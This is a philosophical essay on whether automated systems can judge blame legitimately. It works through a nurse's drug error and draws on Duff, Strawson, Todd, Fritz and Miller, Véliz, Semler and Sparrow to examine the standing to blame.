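# Whether automated systems can legitimately judge moral responsibility and blame

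## What is a judgement of blame, and which automated systems make one?

A person is morally responsible for an act if their relation to it makes them a fair target of praise or blame. Only people used to judge this, including the person hurt by the act, friends, onlookers, courts and disciplinary panels. Computer systems now make some of these judgements. Benefit agencies have used software that makes findings of fraud against claimants, language models draft court judgments, and people ask chatbots who was in the wrong in a quarrel. People disagree about whether a machine can do this legitimately, that is, with a right to make a decision that others should respect. The question is difficult partly because "blame" covers several different things, some of which a machine can easily do.

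An invented case helps to distinguish them. A hospital nurse injects the wrong drug, and it harms the patient. The label on the vial was misleading. The nurse skipped a second check that hospital rules required before the injection, and she dismissed an alarm on the infusion pump, the device that controls the flow of drugs into the patient's vein.

### Cause, fault and liability

The nurse is causally responsible for the harm because her injection produced it. The label also helped produce it, but nobody would call the label a wrongdoer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for wrecking a harbour and a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase. It sets this use aside to discuss the kind of blame that people give up when they forgive someone. Adults of sound mind can also cause harm without being at fault. In an example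 from the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect, so it is doubtful that they are blameworthy.

Moral responsibility therefore requires more than causation. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), describes a common analysis that adds two conditions, control and knowledge. A visitor who knocks over a Ming vase in your hall is not to blame if a running child sent him stumbling into it, or if the vase stood behind a door where he had no reason to expect it. The nurse had control, since nobody jogged her arm, but she did not know that she had the wrong drug. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have known. The label counts in her favour, but the skipped check and the alarm count against her, because hospitals have checks and alarms to catch this kind of error.

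Blameworthiness means deserving blame. It is narrower than moral responsibility, because people are also responsible for their good acts. Someone can be blameworthy even if nobody blames them. The nurse may deserve blame even if the patient's family never learns about the skipped check. Blame is a response to someone as having done wrong without adequate excuse, which people may express or keep to themselves. Altehenger and Menges, in *The point of blaming AI systems*, count open anger, unexpressed resentment and calmly unfriending someone on social media among its forms.

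Legal liability also differs from blameworthiness, and a person can have either without the other. Under a British statute of 1964, a person who reasonably believed that the substance in his possession was baking powder was guilty of an offence if it was in fact a prohibited drug. Lawyers call this strict liability. Duff thinks it unjust because a conviction condemns a person as well as burdening him, and this person has done nothing to deserve condemnation. Conversely, the English offence of criminal damage requires intention or recklessness, so someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness may deserve blame without committing a crime. The nurse's hospital might owe the patient compensation as her employer even if its managers did nothing wrong.

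### Excuse and justification

If a neighbour admits to having driven into your parked car and badly damaged it, you will expect him to explain himself, and one hopes you will not condemn him before he does. Duff uses this example to divide holding someone responsible into two stages. The neighbour is answerable at once, because he owes you an account of what he did. He becomes liable to blame only if his account is inadequate.

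He might say that he swerved to avoid a small boy who had run into the road. That is a justification, a claim that he acted rightly in the circumstances. Or he might say that the steering failed. That is an excuse, a claim that the collision was not his fault even though there was no good reason to hit your car. You can reject either answer even if you believe him. Sparing a snail would be too weak a reason to swerve, and if the steering failed because he never had the car inspected, you can blame him for the neglect.

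The nurse's case resembles the faulty steering case. The misleading label partly excuses her, but the check she skipped was her chance to discover the mistake. She might have had a justification for skipping it if, for instance, the patient had been dying and could not wait the minutes it would have taken.

Philosophers have had trouble stating exactly how a justification differs from an excuse. According to Austin (1956), a person who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while a person who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but accepts only part of the responsibility, or none. A man who drops a tea-tray has a justification if he did it because an emotional storm was about to break out, and an excuse if he did it because there was a wasp. Duff holds that a person who offers an excuse still admits responsibility for the damage, and that only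 someone who denies having acted at all ("it was Jones") denies responsibility. Much of this conflict is verbal, because Duff uses "responsibility" to mean having to answer for the act, while Austin seems to mean something closer to fault. But Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, also reports that agreement on the difference has been hard to reach, though both defences, unlike diplomatic immunity, clear the person. For an automated judge, the exact boundary matters less than the existence of both defences. A system that records only the injection and the harm has established that the nurse has something to answer for, but not that she was to blame.

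### What blame is

Suppose the hospital's board goes through all this and concludes that the nurse was at fault. Whether the board has blamed her depends on what blame is, and so does whether a computer could blame her by reaching the same conclusion.

On cognitive accounts, blame is a judgement of fault, so the board has blamed her. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared praise and dispraise to grading apples, and held that blame adds to the bad grade an implication that the person is responsible. Michael Zimmerman wrote of a "debit" in the wrongdoer's moral ledger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to such views. A conspirator may recognise that his partner's crime is wrong and admire him for its skill, so the judgement can occur without blame. Hanna Pickard argues that blame can also occur without the judgement, since people sometimes blame someone they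 know to be blameless. Gary Watson objected that the account makes blamers into "moral clerks" who record faults from a detached standpoint. Clerical work of this kind is also the sort of work that people give to computers.

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts instead from the emotions, and from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. Strawson observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt will make me resent him in a way the accident won't. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are among what he calls reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. An excuse such as "he didn't know" changes how the injured person sees the injury. Someone who accepts it drops the resentment but still treats the other as a responsible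 adult. A plea such as "he's only a child" changes how the injured person sees the other person. It moves them towards the "objective attitude", in which the other is someone to manage, train or treat rather than someone to quarrel with.

R. Jay Wallace later made the emotional view explicit. He argued that one can hold a person responsible by judging that resentment would be appropriate, but that blaming the person requires actually feeling an emotion. George Sher objected that people blame the emperor Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling any emotion. Defenders of the emotional view can reply that such people merely judge Nero blameworthy. That reply is consistent, but it comes close to making the emotional view true by definition.

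Other philosophers place blame somewhere between judgement and emotion. For Sher, blame combines the belief that someone acted badly with a desire that he had not done so. For T. M. Scanlon, it means judging that someone has impaired a relationship and revising one's attitudes and intentions accordingly. A colleague who stops relying on the nurse because of what she did has blamed her in Scanlon's sense, even if he never raises his voice. Wallace thought that Scanlon's account leaves "the blame out of blame".

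On communicative accounts, blame is a message to the wrongdoer that calls for a reply, such as an apology, an explanation or a protest that the charge is false. Brink and Nelkin (2024) argue that these accounts have difficulty explaining private blame, when a person blames someone but never shows it. Fricker answers this problem in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) by treating "Communicative Blame" as a paradigm, the form from which one can explain the others, without claiming that every instance of blame has all its features. Silent resentment can then still count as blame because of its relation to the spoken kind.

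Whether a machine can blame depends largely on which account of blame we accept. If blame is a judgement of fault, a system that can weigh the label against the skipped check may already be able to blame, or at least to do what a clerk does when assigning blame. If blame requires resentment, a system without feelings cannot blame, however good its conclusions are. On a communicative account, a system can easily generate the wording, but it is doubtful whether there is anyone behind it to whom the nurse could reply.

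### Prediction, finding and condemnation

A computer system that processes the nurse's records could produce a prediction, a finding or a condemnation, and an argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

A system might predict a 30 per cent chance that she makes another drug error within a year. That prediction is based on factors that tend to accompany later errors, such as past incidents, long shifts or the layout of the drug cupboard, and it does not measure her fault. The misleading label, for example, lowers her fault for the injection but raises the chance of another error for as long as the hospital keeps buying the same vials. A manager who retrains her because of the prediction is taking something like Strawson's objective attitude, and need not think ill of her.

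A finding that she was at fault concerns the past and consists of four claims: she gave the injection, the rules required a check, she could have made the check, and she had no adequate excuse or justification for skipping it. She can dispute any of them. On the facts given, a careful finding would attribute little fault to her for trusting the label and more for skipping the check. Whether the alarm adds to her fault would depend partly on what it signalled and how often that pump sounds for no reason. The finding need not reach her and could remain in a file at the hospital's insurer.

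A condemnation, such as "You skipped a check that protects patients, and your patient suffered for it," contains a finding but is also directed at the nurse as a wrongdoer. The wording alone does not always show whether a statement is a finding or a condemnation. "The nurse was negligent" is a finding in an investigator's notes and a condemnation when a disciplinary panel reads it out to her. On Duff's account, a criminal conviction is both, since the offender suffers censure on top of the loss of money or freedom.

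Current systems fall at different points on this scale:

- Risk scores are predictions: COMPAS, a tool that assists US courts with bail and sentencing, rates defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend or fail to appear, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, explain.
- Automated fraud findings against benefit claimants are findings of a serious kind, because fraud implies deliberate deceit, and a penalty notice brings them close to condemnation.
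- A draft judgment from a language model has the wording of a finding, and in a criminal case that of a condemnation, but it has no legal force unless a judge adopts it.
- A chatbot's answer to the question who was wrong is a finding without official force, and it takes the form of a condemnation when the person in the wrong is the user.

People can also use an output in a way that does not match its kind. For their experiments on bail, Lima and colleagues converted COMPAS scores of 1 to 5 into advice to grant bail and scores of 6 to 10 into advice to deny it. A score of 6 does not mean that the defendant has done anything wrong, but a defendant kept in jail because of it bears a burden that looks much like punishment.

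### Whether a verdict is correct, and other questions

Suppose a system finds the nurse at fault. Unlike a prediction, this finding can't be checked by waiting, because no later event will show whether her excuse was good enough. The COMPAS data that Lima and colleagues used, by contrast, record whether each defendant reoffended within two years. Whether a finding of fault is correct depends on the evidence and also on norms, such as how much care a nurse owes her patient when a label misleads her, so people who disagree about the norms will disagree about the system's error rate.

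One can also ask whether whoever gave the verdict was entitled to give it. Philosophers use the term "standing to blame" for a particular party's entitlement to blame a particular person. The philosopher G. A. Cohen considered the retort "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?" and pointed out that someone who says this is denying the critic's right to make the criticism, not its soundness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the point to jurisdiction in law. A colleague who skips the same check every week may lack standing even if every word of his rebuke is true. A disciplinary panel may act within its powers and still reach the wrong verdict because it misread the pump's log.

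The third question is whether people accept the verdict. This is a factual question about their attitudes, so surveys can answer it, but they do not answer the other two. In two experiments with 200 participants each, Lima and colleagues found that people blamed AI systems and human beings to a similar degree for the same bail task. Yet the researchers also describe a consensus among scholars that blaming an automated agent is morally inappropriate. Altehenger and Menges argue that it can make good sense, but they base this on the functions that blame serves, not on how many people blame machines. Acceptance also leaves the other two questions open when the machine is the judge. A benefit claimant may accept a finding and repay money without protest because she assumes that the computer must be right, but the finding may still be false, or the agency may have had no right to make it in that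 way.

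## Who has standing to blame someone?

Suppose a colleague tells the nurse that she should have done the second check, and the nurse answers, "Who are you to blame me? You skip it every week." She is challenging her colleague's right to criticise her, without denying that she skipped the check or offering an excuse or a justification. Cohen discussed this kind of retort in *Casting the First Stone* (2006).

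More evidence, such as the pump's log or the hospital's rules, would not help the colleague answer her question. Patrick Todd makes this point in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), and he therefore separates standing from the requirement that a critic have good grounds for believing someone guilty. A porter who has heard only a rumour about the injection should hold back, but he can remedy that by finding out what happened, which the colleague already knows.

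Philosophers have mostly proposed that critics lose standing to blame when they are hypocritical, when they are complicit in the wrong, or when the matter is none of their business. The nurse has four critics who differ in these respects: the patient, the colleague who skips the same check, the manager who bought the vials with the misleading label, and a stranger who read about the case in a newspaper.

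### Hypocrisy and commitment

On R. Jay Wallace's (2010) account, the colleague's blame is wrong because it violates the equal standing of persons. Everybody has an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval, and morality protects that interest until we violate its requirements by treating others badly. The colleague assumes that the nurse lost this protection by skipping the check, but acts as though he still has his own. He thereby treats his interests as more important than hers. Wallace held that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct, and that hypocrites fail to honour this commitment.

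Todd objects that decent people often blame others without examining themselves. If a friend promises to collect you from the airport and doesn't turn up, you can be annoyed with her without first reviewing how well you keep your own promises. So the commitment can't be a duty that arises every time someone blames. But if it is only a general duty to examine oneself from time to time, the colleague might fulfil it on some other day and still blame the nurse hypocritically.

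Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, agree with Wallace that the problem is ultimately one of equality. But they point out that the colleague's attitude would be objectionable even if he kept it to himself and the nurse suffered no disapproval. They focus instead on the fact that he is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for skipping the check, and nothing justifies the difference.

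Fritz and Miller argue that by exempting himself, the colleague rejects the impartiality of morality with respect to this rule. Impartiality follows from the equality of persons, so he rejects that too. But equality gives each person the right to blame others for breaking moral rules. The colleague has therefore rejected the basis of his own right, and they hold that anyone who does this forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable. They compare him to a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance.

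The last step is the hardest to accept, because Fritz and Miller also derive from equality the right to expect that others will not harm us unjustly. A violent man who condemns everyone's violence except his own does not forfeit that right, so they need a reason to think that he can still forfeit the right to blame.

On their account, the colleague's record is only evidence of his present dispositions. If he skips the check out of weakness and feels awful every time, he is not a hypocrite, and he may blame the nurse. The same is true if he skipped checks twenty years ago, has forgotten it, and would feel guilty if someone reminded him.

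Favouritism raises a difficulty for this view. Suppose a supervisor reprimands the nurse but never reprimands a favourite who does the same thing. Fritz and Miller accept that a supervisor with a settled bias lacks standing to blame either of them. Todd disagrees. The nurse would naturally complain that the supervisor has a right to blame both of them but uses it only against her. In a harder example, a terrorist tells Westerners that they cannot condemn his attack on Paris because they barely noticed a similar attack in Turkey. They may deserve criticism for their indifference, but it would be bizarre if they therefore had no standing to condemn the attack on Paris. Todd seems right, but the dispute continues. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) replies to three challenges from philosophers who doubt that hypocrites lose their standing because they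 reject equality.

Todd holds that a critic has standing if and only if they are committed to the values that condemn what the other person did. To be committed to a value, a critic must endorse it and have at least some motivation to act on it, a definition that matters a good deal when the critic is a machine. Todd supports his view with the example of three shopkeepers who are furious at shoplifters. Simon shoplifts from other shops. Sebastian has often set out to do so, but each time his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel would like to shoplift but has no car. Only Simon has stolen anything, yet it would be odd if the other two had better standing just because circumstances prevented them from stealing.

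Fritz and Miller count people as hypocrites only if they have actually broken the rule, so Samuel is not a hypocrite by their definition. Most of their argument still applies to him, since he presumably wouldn't blame himself if he stole.

Todd's account also allows people to regain standing. A man who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 and has since become a devoted father may blame a young man who abandons his own family, but he can't claim to be baffled that anyone could behave like that. Todd admits he has no deeper explanation of why commitment should matter, and suggests that the fact that it matters may simply be a basic moral fact.

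On this view, the nurse's colleague lacks standing if he thinks the check is a waste of time, but has it if he believes in the check and struggles to keep to it. Standing also depends on how broadly we describe the value at stake, and almost anyone counts as a hypocrite if the description is broad enough. Suppose the patient is a bus driver who ignores warning lights on his dashboard. If the value is checking drugs before injecting them, he may be fully committed to it. If it is taking care of people whose lives are in your hands, he may have no better standing than the colleague.

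### Complicity

Even if the manager has never skipped a check, the nurse could still tell her, "You bought the vials." Cohen called this kind of reply "You're involved in it yourself". It applies when the critic ordered the act, asked for it, helped with it or supplied the means. Cohen distinguished it from a charge of hypocrisy because the critic need not have done anything similar, or even anything wrong. A Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying his orders, even if the subordinate should have refused and accepted death, though other people can still condemn the subordinate.

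Todd thinks a critic's involvement in a wrong matters only as evidence of the critic's values. Some replies on Cohen's list, such as "you forced me to do it", tend to show that the accused person was not responsible, so they do not concern standing. To test the others, Todd imagines Jonas, a Nazi officer who secretly works against the regime. To keep his cover, Jonas must order someone to watch a camp fence and sound the alarm if prisoners escape. He chooses Thomas, the guard he believes is most likely to let them go. Thomas sounds the alarm, and the prisoners are caught and executed. Although Jonas gave the order, it seems appropriate for him to blame Thomas for obeying it.

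In Matt King's counterexample about a smaller wrong, Charlie takes his friend Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next to an excellent ice cream shop, and then scolds him for buying a scoop. King thinks Charlie's part in the lapse makes his blame unfair even if he did nothing wrong in choosing the restaurant. Todd answers that the choice shows too little concern for Linus's goal. That may be true of most people who would do this, but King allows that Charlie might reasonably have believed Linus would resist. If he did, Todd has to say that Charlie may scold Linus, and many readers will agree with King instead.

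The manager's standing therefore depends partly on why she bought the vials. If she ignored warnings about the labels because the vials were cheap, Todd would say she can't blame the nurse because she has shown how little she cares about patients' safety. If there was a national shortage and she bought the only vials available, Todd would let her blame the nurse, but Cohen would still count her involvement against her.

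It also matters which fault she is criticising. She helped cause the nurse's mistake about the drug, but she did nothing to make the nurse skip the check. She might therefore lack standing to blame the nurse for trusting the label but still have standing to blame the nurse for skipping the check. Even then, it would be decent of her to mention the vials before the nurse does.

### Whose business it is

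The stranger is not a hypocrite and had nothing to do with the injection. But if he recognises the nurse in a supermarket and blames her for it, she can reply that it is none of his business. One reason for requiring that the wrong be the blamer's business is that relationships give people a say in one another's conduct. In Todd's example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner Ira. A member of Ian's family may tell him to stop, but an acquaintance should probably keep quiet even though the criticism is sound. Another reason, which Todd attributes to Amy McKiernan, is that outsiders often don't know the relevant circumstances. The stranger may not know that the label was misleading.

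Todd nevertheless separates this condition from the others, because the acquaintance may still feel indignant on Ira's behalf. In Todd's terms, the acquaintance lacks standing with Ian, whereas someone who treats his own partner the same way and doesn't care lacks standing with morality. Luck can decide who has standing with Ian, since it may be an accident that one person became his friend and another did not.

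The patient clearly satisfies the business condition, because the nurse injected him. The colleague and the manager satisfy it too, because they work with her and share responsibility for the hospital's patients. Even the stranger may have some claim, because he might be a patient there next year and how hospitals give drugs is a matter of public concern. But that is a better reason to write to the hospital or its regulator than to confront the nurse while she is shopping.

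### What a critic without standing loses

A critic who lacks standing might lose the right to express blame, the right to demand an answer, or both. On Todd's view, a stranger who lacks standing loses only the right to express blame, while a hypocritical colleague should not even feel it. Fritz and Miller also apply their condition for standing to private blame and to blame expressed to third parties, as when someone complains about a politician to friends in a bar.

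An important part of standing to blame is the right to an answer. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, drawing on the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, describes blame as a demand that the other person take the criticism seriously, often against their will. People expect someone who makes such a demand to have some authority to make it. If the critic lacks that authority, the target has no duty to respond.

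Someone can have the right to speak without having the right to an answer. Suppose the colleague sees the nurse about to give another injection and says, "You skipped the check last time. Do it now." However hypocritical he is, he should say it and she should listen, because another patient is at risk. She still doesn't owe him an apology or an explanation for the earlier injection. She owes the patient both, and the hospital an explanation, whatever the colleague does. Fritz and Miller can accept this example, because they treat standing as only one of several considerations that bear on whether someone ought to blame. A hypocrite clearly loses the right to an answer and normally loses the right to reproach as well, though an emergency can override the loss of the right to reproach.

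Someone who asks "Who are you to blame me?" can also be questioning the charge. If the nurse points out that everyone on the ward skips the check, she may mean that nobody there treats it as a real obligation. Similarly, Todd notes that when young people tell their parents, "You went to parties with alcohol too," they often mean that the parties were harmless. "You would have done the same" is also ambiguous. It challenges the critic's standing if it means that he doesn't care about patients, but it is closer to an excuse if it means that anyone would have skipped the check on such a busy night. Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that challenges to standing are useful because they start a conversation in which the two sides can reach a shared understanding of the alleged wrong. The nurse and her colleague might start by accusing each other and then discover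 that their ward has abandoned a safety rule.

### Doubts about standing

Macalester Bell (2013) argued that philosophers should drop these conditions. She observed that nobody thinks people lose their standing to blame by being petty, mean or arrogant, so it is unclear why hypocrites should. Blame can also be useful despite the blamer's faults. The nurse can learn from the colleague's criticism even if he never heeds it himself. Bell also worried that almost nobody would meet the conditions, since nearly everyone has lied or cheated at some point, which would make almost all blame inappropriate.

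Fritz and Miller answer each point. Arrogance need not involve exempting oneself from a rule, because an arrogant nurse might keep every rule and despise those who don't. The usefulness of a criticism is separate from the critic's right to make it. And a condition that bars people only while they exempt themselves leaves plenty of reformed liars free to blame other liars. The second and third answers are convincing. The first depends on their argument that people who exempt themselves forfeit a right, and that argument has the problems described above.

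A referee for Todd's paper suggested that there might be nothing wrong with the colleague's indignation at the nurse, only with his feeling none at himself. Todd replies with the example of a colleague of yours who never answers emails on time and never blames himself for it. That is already annoying, but more so when he complains that you were slow to answer him, so Todd concludes that his blame must add something objectionable.

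Hypocrisy does add something objectionable to blame, but it may not be a lack of standing. Arguing against Fritz and Miller, Todd distinguished lacking a right to blame from using that right unfairly. A sceptic can likewise say that the hypocrite has as much right to blame as anyone, but uses it unfairly by sparing himself. King has a similar view, though he doesn't use the term "standing". He thinks hypocrites get their priorities wrong by attending to other people's faults when they should attend to their own.

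These replies make it doubtful that hypocrisy removes the right to blame, but they do much less to undermine the business condition. Even if the stranger in the supermarket were fair, well informed and hard on himself, the nurse would owe him no account of what she did. Only some people and bodies can call her to account, and this part of standing matters most in a court.

### The criminal trial as a call to answer

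Duff builds on this point in his account of the criminal trial, describing a political community in *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual* as a shared enterprise with a limited range of common business. Just as a university does not concern itself with every part of its members' lives, a liberal state should not punish every wrong. Its criminal law should cover public wrongs, those that violate the values by which the community defines itself. Such wrongs are the business of all citizens, so the stranger can join in condemning them through a court even though he has no right to interrogate the nurse himself.

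Suppose a prosecutor charges the nurse with criminal negligence. On Duff's account, the court first calls on her to answer to the charge. She can answer by pleading not guilty, which leaves the prosecution to prove its case. If it proves that she committed the offence, she must answer for it, either by offering a defence that justifies or excuses what she did or by accepting the conviction. The court addresses the conviction and its censure to her, and Duff hopes she will come to accept that judgement as her own. He calls this communication rather than mere expression because the court seeks a response from her, though she may refuse to give one.

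Duff also regards the trial as a way of including both the victim and the defendant. The whole community takes up the wrong done to the victim and treats the defendant as a fellow citizen who can account for herself. A state could protect patients by quietly removing dangerous nurses from hospitals, but it would then be managing the nurses without asking them to account for their conduct. Duff concludes that trials are legitimate only if defendants have a fair chance to answer.

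If a court's authority rests on this relationship, the state can damage it. *Blame, Moral Standing and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Trial* (Duff, 2010) considers offenders whom the state has seriously wronged, for instance by leaving them in unjust deprivation. Duff argues that calling people to account is reciprocal. If a community has not treated certain people as citizens, they may refuse to answer to it as citizens, even if they are guilty and what they did was wrong. Victor Tadros reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a state is complicit in crimes when it helps to produce the conditions in which people commit them. Erin Kelly makes a related criticism of the United States, arguing that material inequality and racial discrimination in policing and sentencing undermine officials' standing to blame.

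Although the nurse is not an excluded citizen, Tadros's argument might apply to her if the hospital were public and a ministry had chosen the misleading vials to save money. If the state then prosecuted her, it would be in roughly the same position as the manager.

Lacey and Pickard (2020), in *Criminal Law as a Regulative Public Institution*, reject the comparison between states and private critics. In their view, the basic function of criminal law is to regulate harmful conduct, and moral blame is not fundamental to it. A state therefore cannot lose standing through hypocrisy, complicity or meddling, as a person might. Severe injustice instead raises the question of whether the state's power is legitimate at all. Their view avoids the awkward result that a court could try a rich burglar but not a poor one. But it doesn't fit easily with what a court communicates to a defendant by convicting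 her. If the court is telling the nurse that she has done wrong, she can naturally ask what right it has to tell her so.

A state's loss of standing also does more harm than a private critic's. The patient can still blame the nurse if the manager can't, but if the state can't try her, usually no other court can, and the patient is denied a trial despite having done nothing to forfeit one. Duff's appeal to reciprocity suggests that the state could reduce this harm by answering for its own part. A ministry that had bought the vials could submit to a public inquiry into the purchase while the nurse stood trial for skipping the check.

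## Can a machine itself have standing to blame?

Suppose the hospital uses a program to track its drug supplies. While matching vials to injections, the program detects the skipped check and sends the nurse a message: "You skipped a check that protects patients, and your patient suffered for it." Nobody at the hospital requested, reviewed or approved the message. If the manager had approved it, the nurse could treat it as the manager's criticism and question the manager's standing. Because nobody did, the program is the only possible critic.

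Most philosophers who write about machines and blame ask whether people can blame machines. Their arguments also bear on whether a machine can blame a person, but usually only with an added premise about what kind of thing can blame.

### A critic with a clean record

It is hard to see how the nurse could accuse the program of hypocrisy. It has never given an injection, so it has never skipped a check, and it applies the same test to every entry in the records, with no exemption for itself. A programmer could even make it log a reprimand for its own stock errors.

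A program can't be accused of hypocrisy, but neither can a parking meter, so this doesn't show that the program has standing to blame. On Fritz and Miller's account, hypocrites lose the right to blame because they reject the equality of persons that gives them that right. If a program isn't one of those persons, it never had the right, and not being a hypocrite doesn't give it one.

On Todd's account, critics must be committed to the value that condemns the act, so a clean record isn't enough. If commitment required only reliable behaviour, the program would be more committed to the second check than anyone on the ward, but if it means caring whether patients get hurt, the program probably has none. The charge of complicity raises the same problem. If the program had recommended the misleading vials to the manager, Cohen's reply, "You're involved in it yourself", would seem to fit. But Todd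 treats involvement as evidence of the critic's values, and it can't be evidence of values the critic doesn't have.

It is also hard to show that the injection is the program's business, since the program isn't the patient, a colleague or a fellow citizen. Briggs, in *Blame, What is it Good For?*, describes a robot that seems to have a better claim. The robot delivers parcels in an office complex and asks an employee, Bob, to take some of them. Bob agrees, but an urgent parcel never arrives. He may have stolen it or forgotten it, found the office locked, left it with someone with a similar name, or delivered it only for somebody else to take it. Briggs wants robots to distinguish these cases so that they can decide what to entrust to Bob in future. Whether the robot should tell Bob what it concludes is a separate question, which depends partly on manners.

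If Bob simply forgot, a human colleague in the robot's place would have a grievance, because Bob broke a promise to them. The robot has a record of the promise, but it is doubtful that Bob has wronged it. The person waiting for the parcel is the one with a complaint.

### Whether an unfeeling critic can hold anyone to account

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can be a moral agent unless it can feel. A moral agent, for her, acts for moral reasons and is accountable for what it does. She borrows the zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without being sad. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble zombies in some of the tasks they perform. The first four steps below are her argument, and the last two extend it to blaming:

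1. Something that cannot feel cannot value anything.
2. Something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so it is not answerable to others for what it does.
3. Algorithms cannot feel.
4. Algorithms are therefore not answerable to others.
5. Only those who are answerable to moral demands have standing to make such demands of other people.
6. Algorithms therefore have no standing to blame.

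Véliz's conclusion is about whether algorithms can be responsible. The claim that they can't have standing to blame is an inference from her view. Todd's account would allow a shorter inference, since something without values can't be committed to any.

Véliz supports the link between feeling and valuing by imagining a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves its foot, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She describes the "values" of an unfeeling AI as items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. The supply program might give patient safety a very high weight, but on her view the patient's suffering still wouldn't matter to it.

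Véliz can accept that a tired doctor can treat a patient well without feeling any sympathy at that moment, because she requires only that a moral agent know what pain and pleasure are like. She also allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler (2025) poses a more serious challenge in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised. Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, and that an unfeeling agent could know that breaking a promise would upset someone and treat that as a reason to keep it. Véliz would presumably reply that for such an agent the other person's distress is only an instruction, as she says of a robot programmed to carry people's heavy shopping. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so it is hard to see what observation could settle the disagreement.

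Some of Véliz's supporting claims are dated. She wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. Users can now often get a language model to withdraw a criticism by mentioning an excuse, such as the misleading label, so at least its output responds somewhat to reasons. But a model may also withdraw a sound criticism because the user keeps complaining, and neither withdrawal shows that anything matters to the model.

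Véliz also answers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She replies, in part, that rules are only proxies for moral reasons. A program designed to avoid making people cry would go wrong when a child needed a vaccination, and if a programmer added that exception, the program would fail in the next unforeseen case. This argument is stronger against hand-written rules than against systems that learn from many examples. She gives more weight to a practical reply, that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who built and used them escape responsibility. That concern matters a great deal when a machine has done harm, but less here, because the program's makers would remain responsible for it even if it had standing to criticise the nurse.

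Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms don't feel, but she can't prove that rocks don't either. She puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms do, and accepts that machines with feelings might one day have values of their own. Semler thinks that an unfeeling moral agent is possible, but that doesn't make the supply program one, because Semler also argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and therefore never act intentionally.

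The added premise, that critics must themselves be answerable, is false as it stands. Suppose a father promises his four-year-old daughter a trip to the zoo and forgets. She is hardly answerable for her own promises yet, but she can complain about his, and he owes her an apology. She has standing because he let her down. Semler's thesis gives a reason to think that an unfeeling machine could never have standing in this way. Even if it were a moral agent that could wrong people, they couldn't wrong it, because it would have no welfare or rights. Semler assumes that moral status depends on consciousness, and notes that some philosophers disagree.

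So an unfeeling machine would always be blaming people for what they did to someone else. Answerability is a more plausible requirement for critics who were not wronged themselves. The nurse did not inject her colleague, and when he tells her that the check matters, he has to be ready to say whether he does it himself.

Semler addresses standing more directly by asking which roles an unfeeling moral agent could fill. A car mechanic has to decide whether to move a customer up the queue because her cat is sick. Semler thinks an artificial agent could do this, because the customer needs only someone who will weigh her claim properly. The case of a military commander deciding whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her is different, because their relationship matters too. Semler mentions jurors among the cases that are harder to place.

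Recording a finding of fault in a file seems closer to the mechanic's decision, while reproaching someone seems closer to the commander's, particularly if the critic is angry and wants an apology. Semler's artificial agents could act angry but would feel no anger, so they could not blame anyone on Wallace's account, which makes emotion essential to blame.

### Standing behind one's words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) starts from what gives moral claims their force. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who held that ethics is personal in a way that science is not.

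In Sparrow's example "Life-support", Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life; otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often favoured his own family. Adam loves him and can't decide what the doctors should do. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts with astounding accuracy what a panel of experts would advise, and he follows its advice and sleeps well.

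Sparrow thinks Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about a noise in his car. Neither of them is being shallow. A calculation is the same whoever does it, but the decision about Zack is Adam's, as is the remorse if it turns out badly.

That part of the example has little to do with the nurse, because nobody has asked her to hand over a decision. What Sparrow goes on to say about advisers is more relevant. Some people have something to say on a moral question, while others can utter the same sentence and have nothing to say. In his words, the first "stand behind" what they say. One can construct an argument about blame from this:

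1. The force of a moral claim depends partly on whether the speaker stands behind it.
2. To stand behind it, a speaker needs a life that could show an understanding of what is at stake, and a face and body that let other people distinguish serious speech from glib speech.
3. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
4. Machines therefore have no moral authority.
5. Standing to blame requires moral authority.
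6. Machines therefore have no standing to blame.

Sparrow argues for the first four steps, and he is discussing moral advice. Applying them to blame is an inference.

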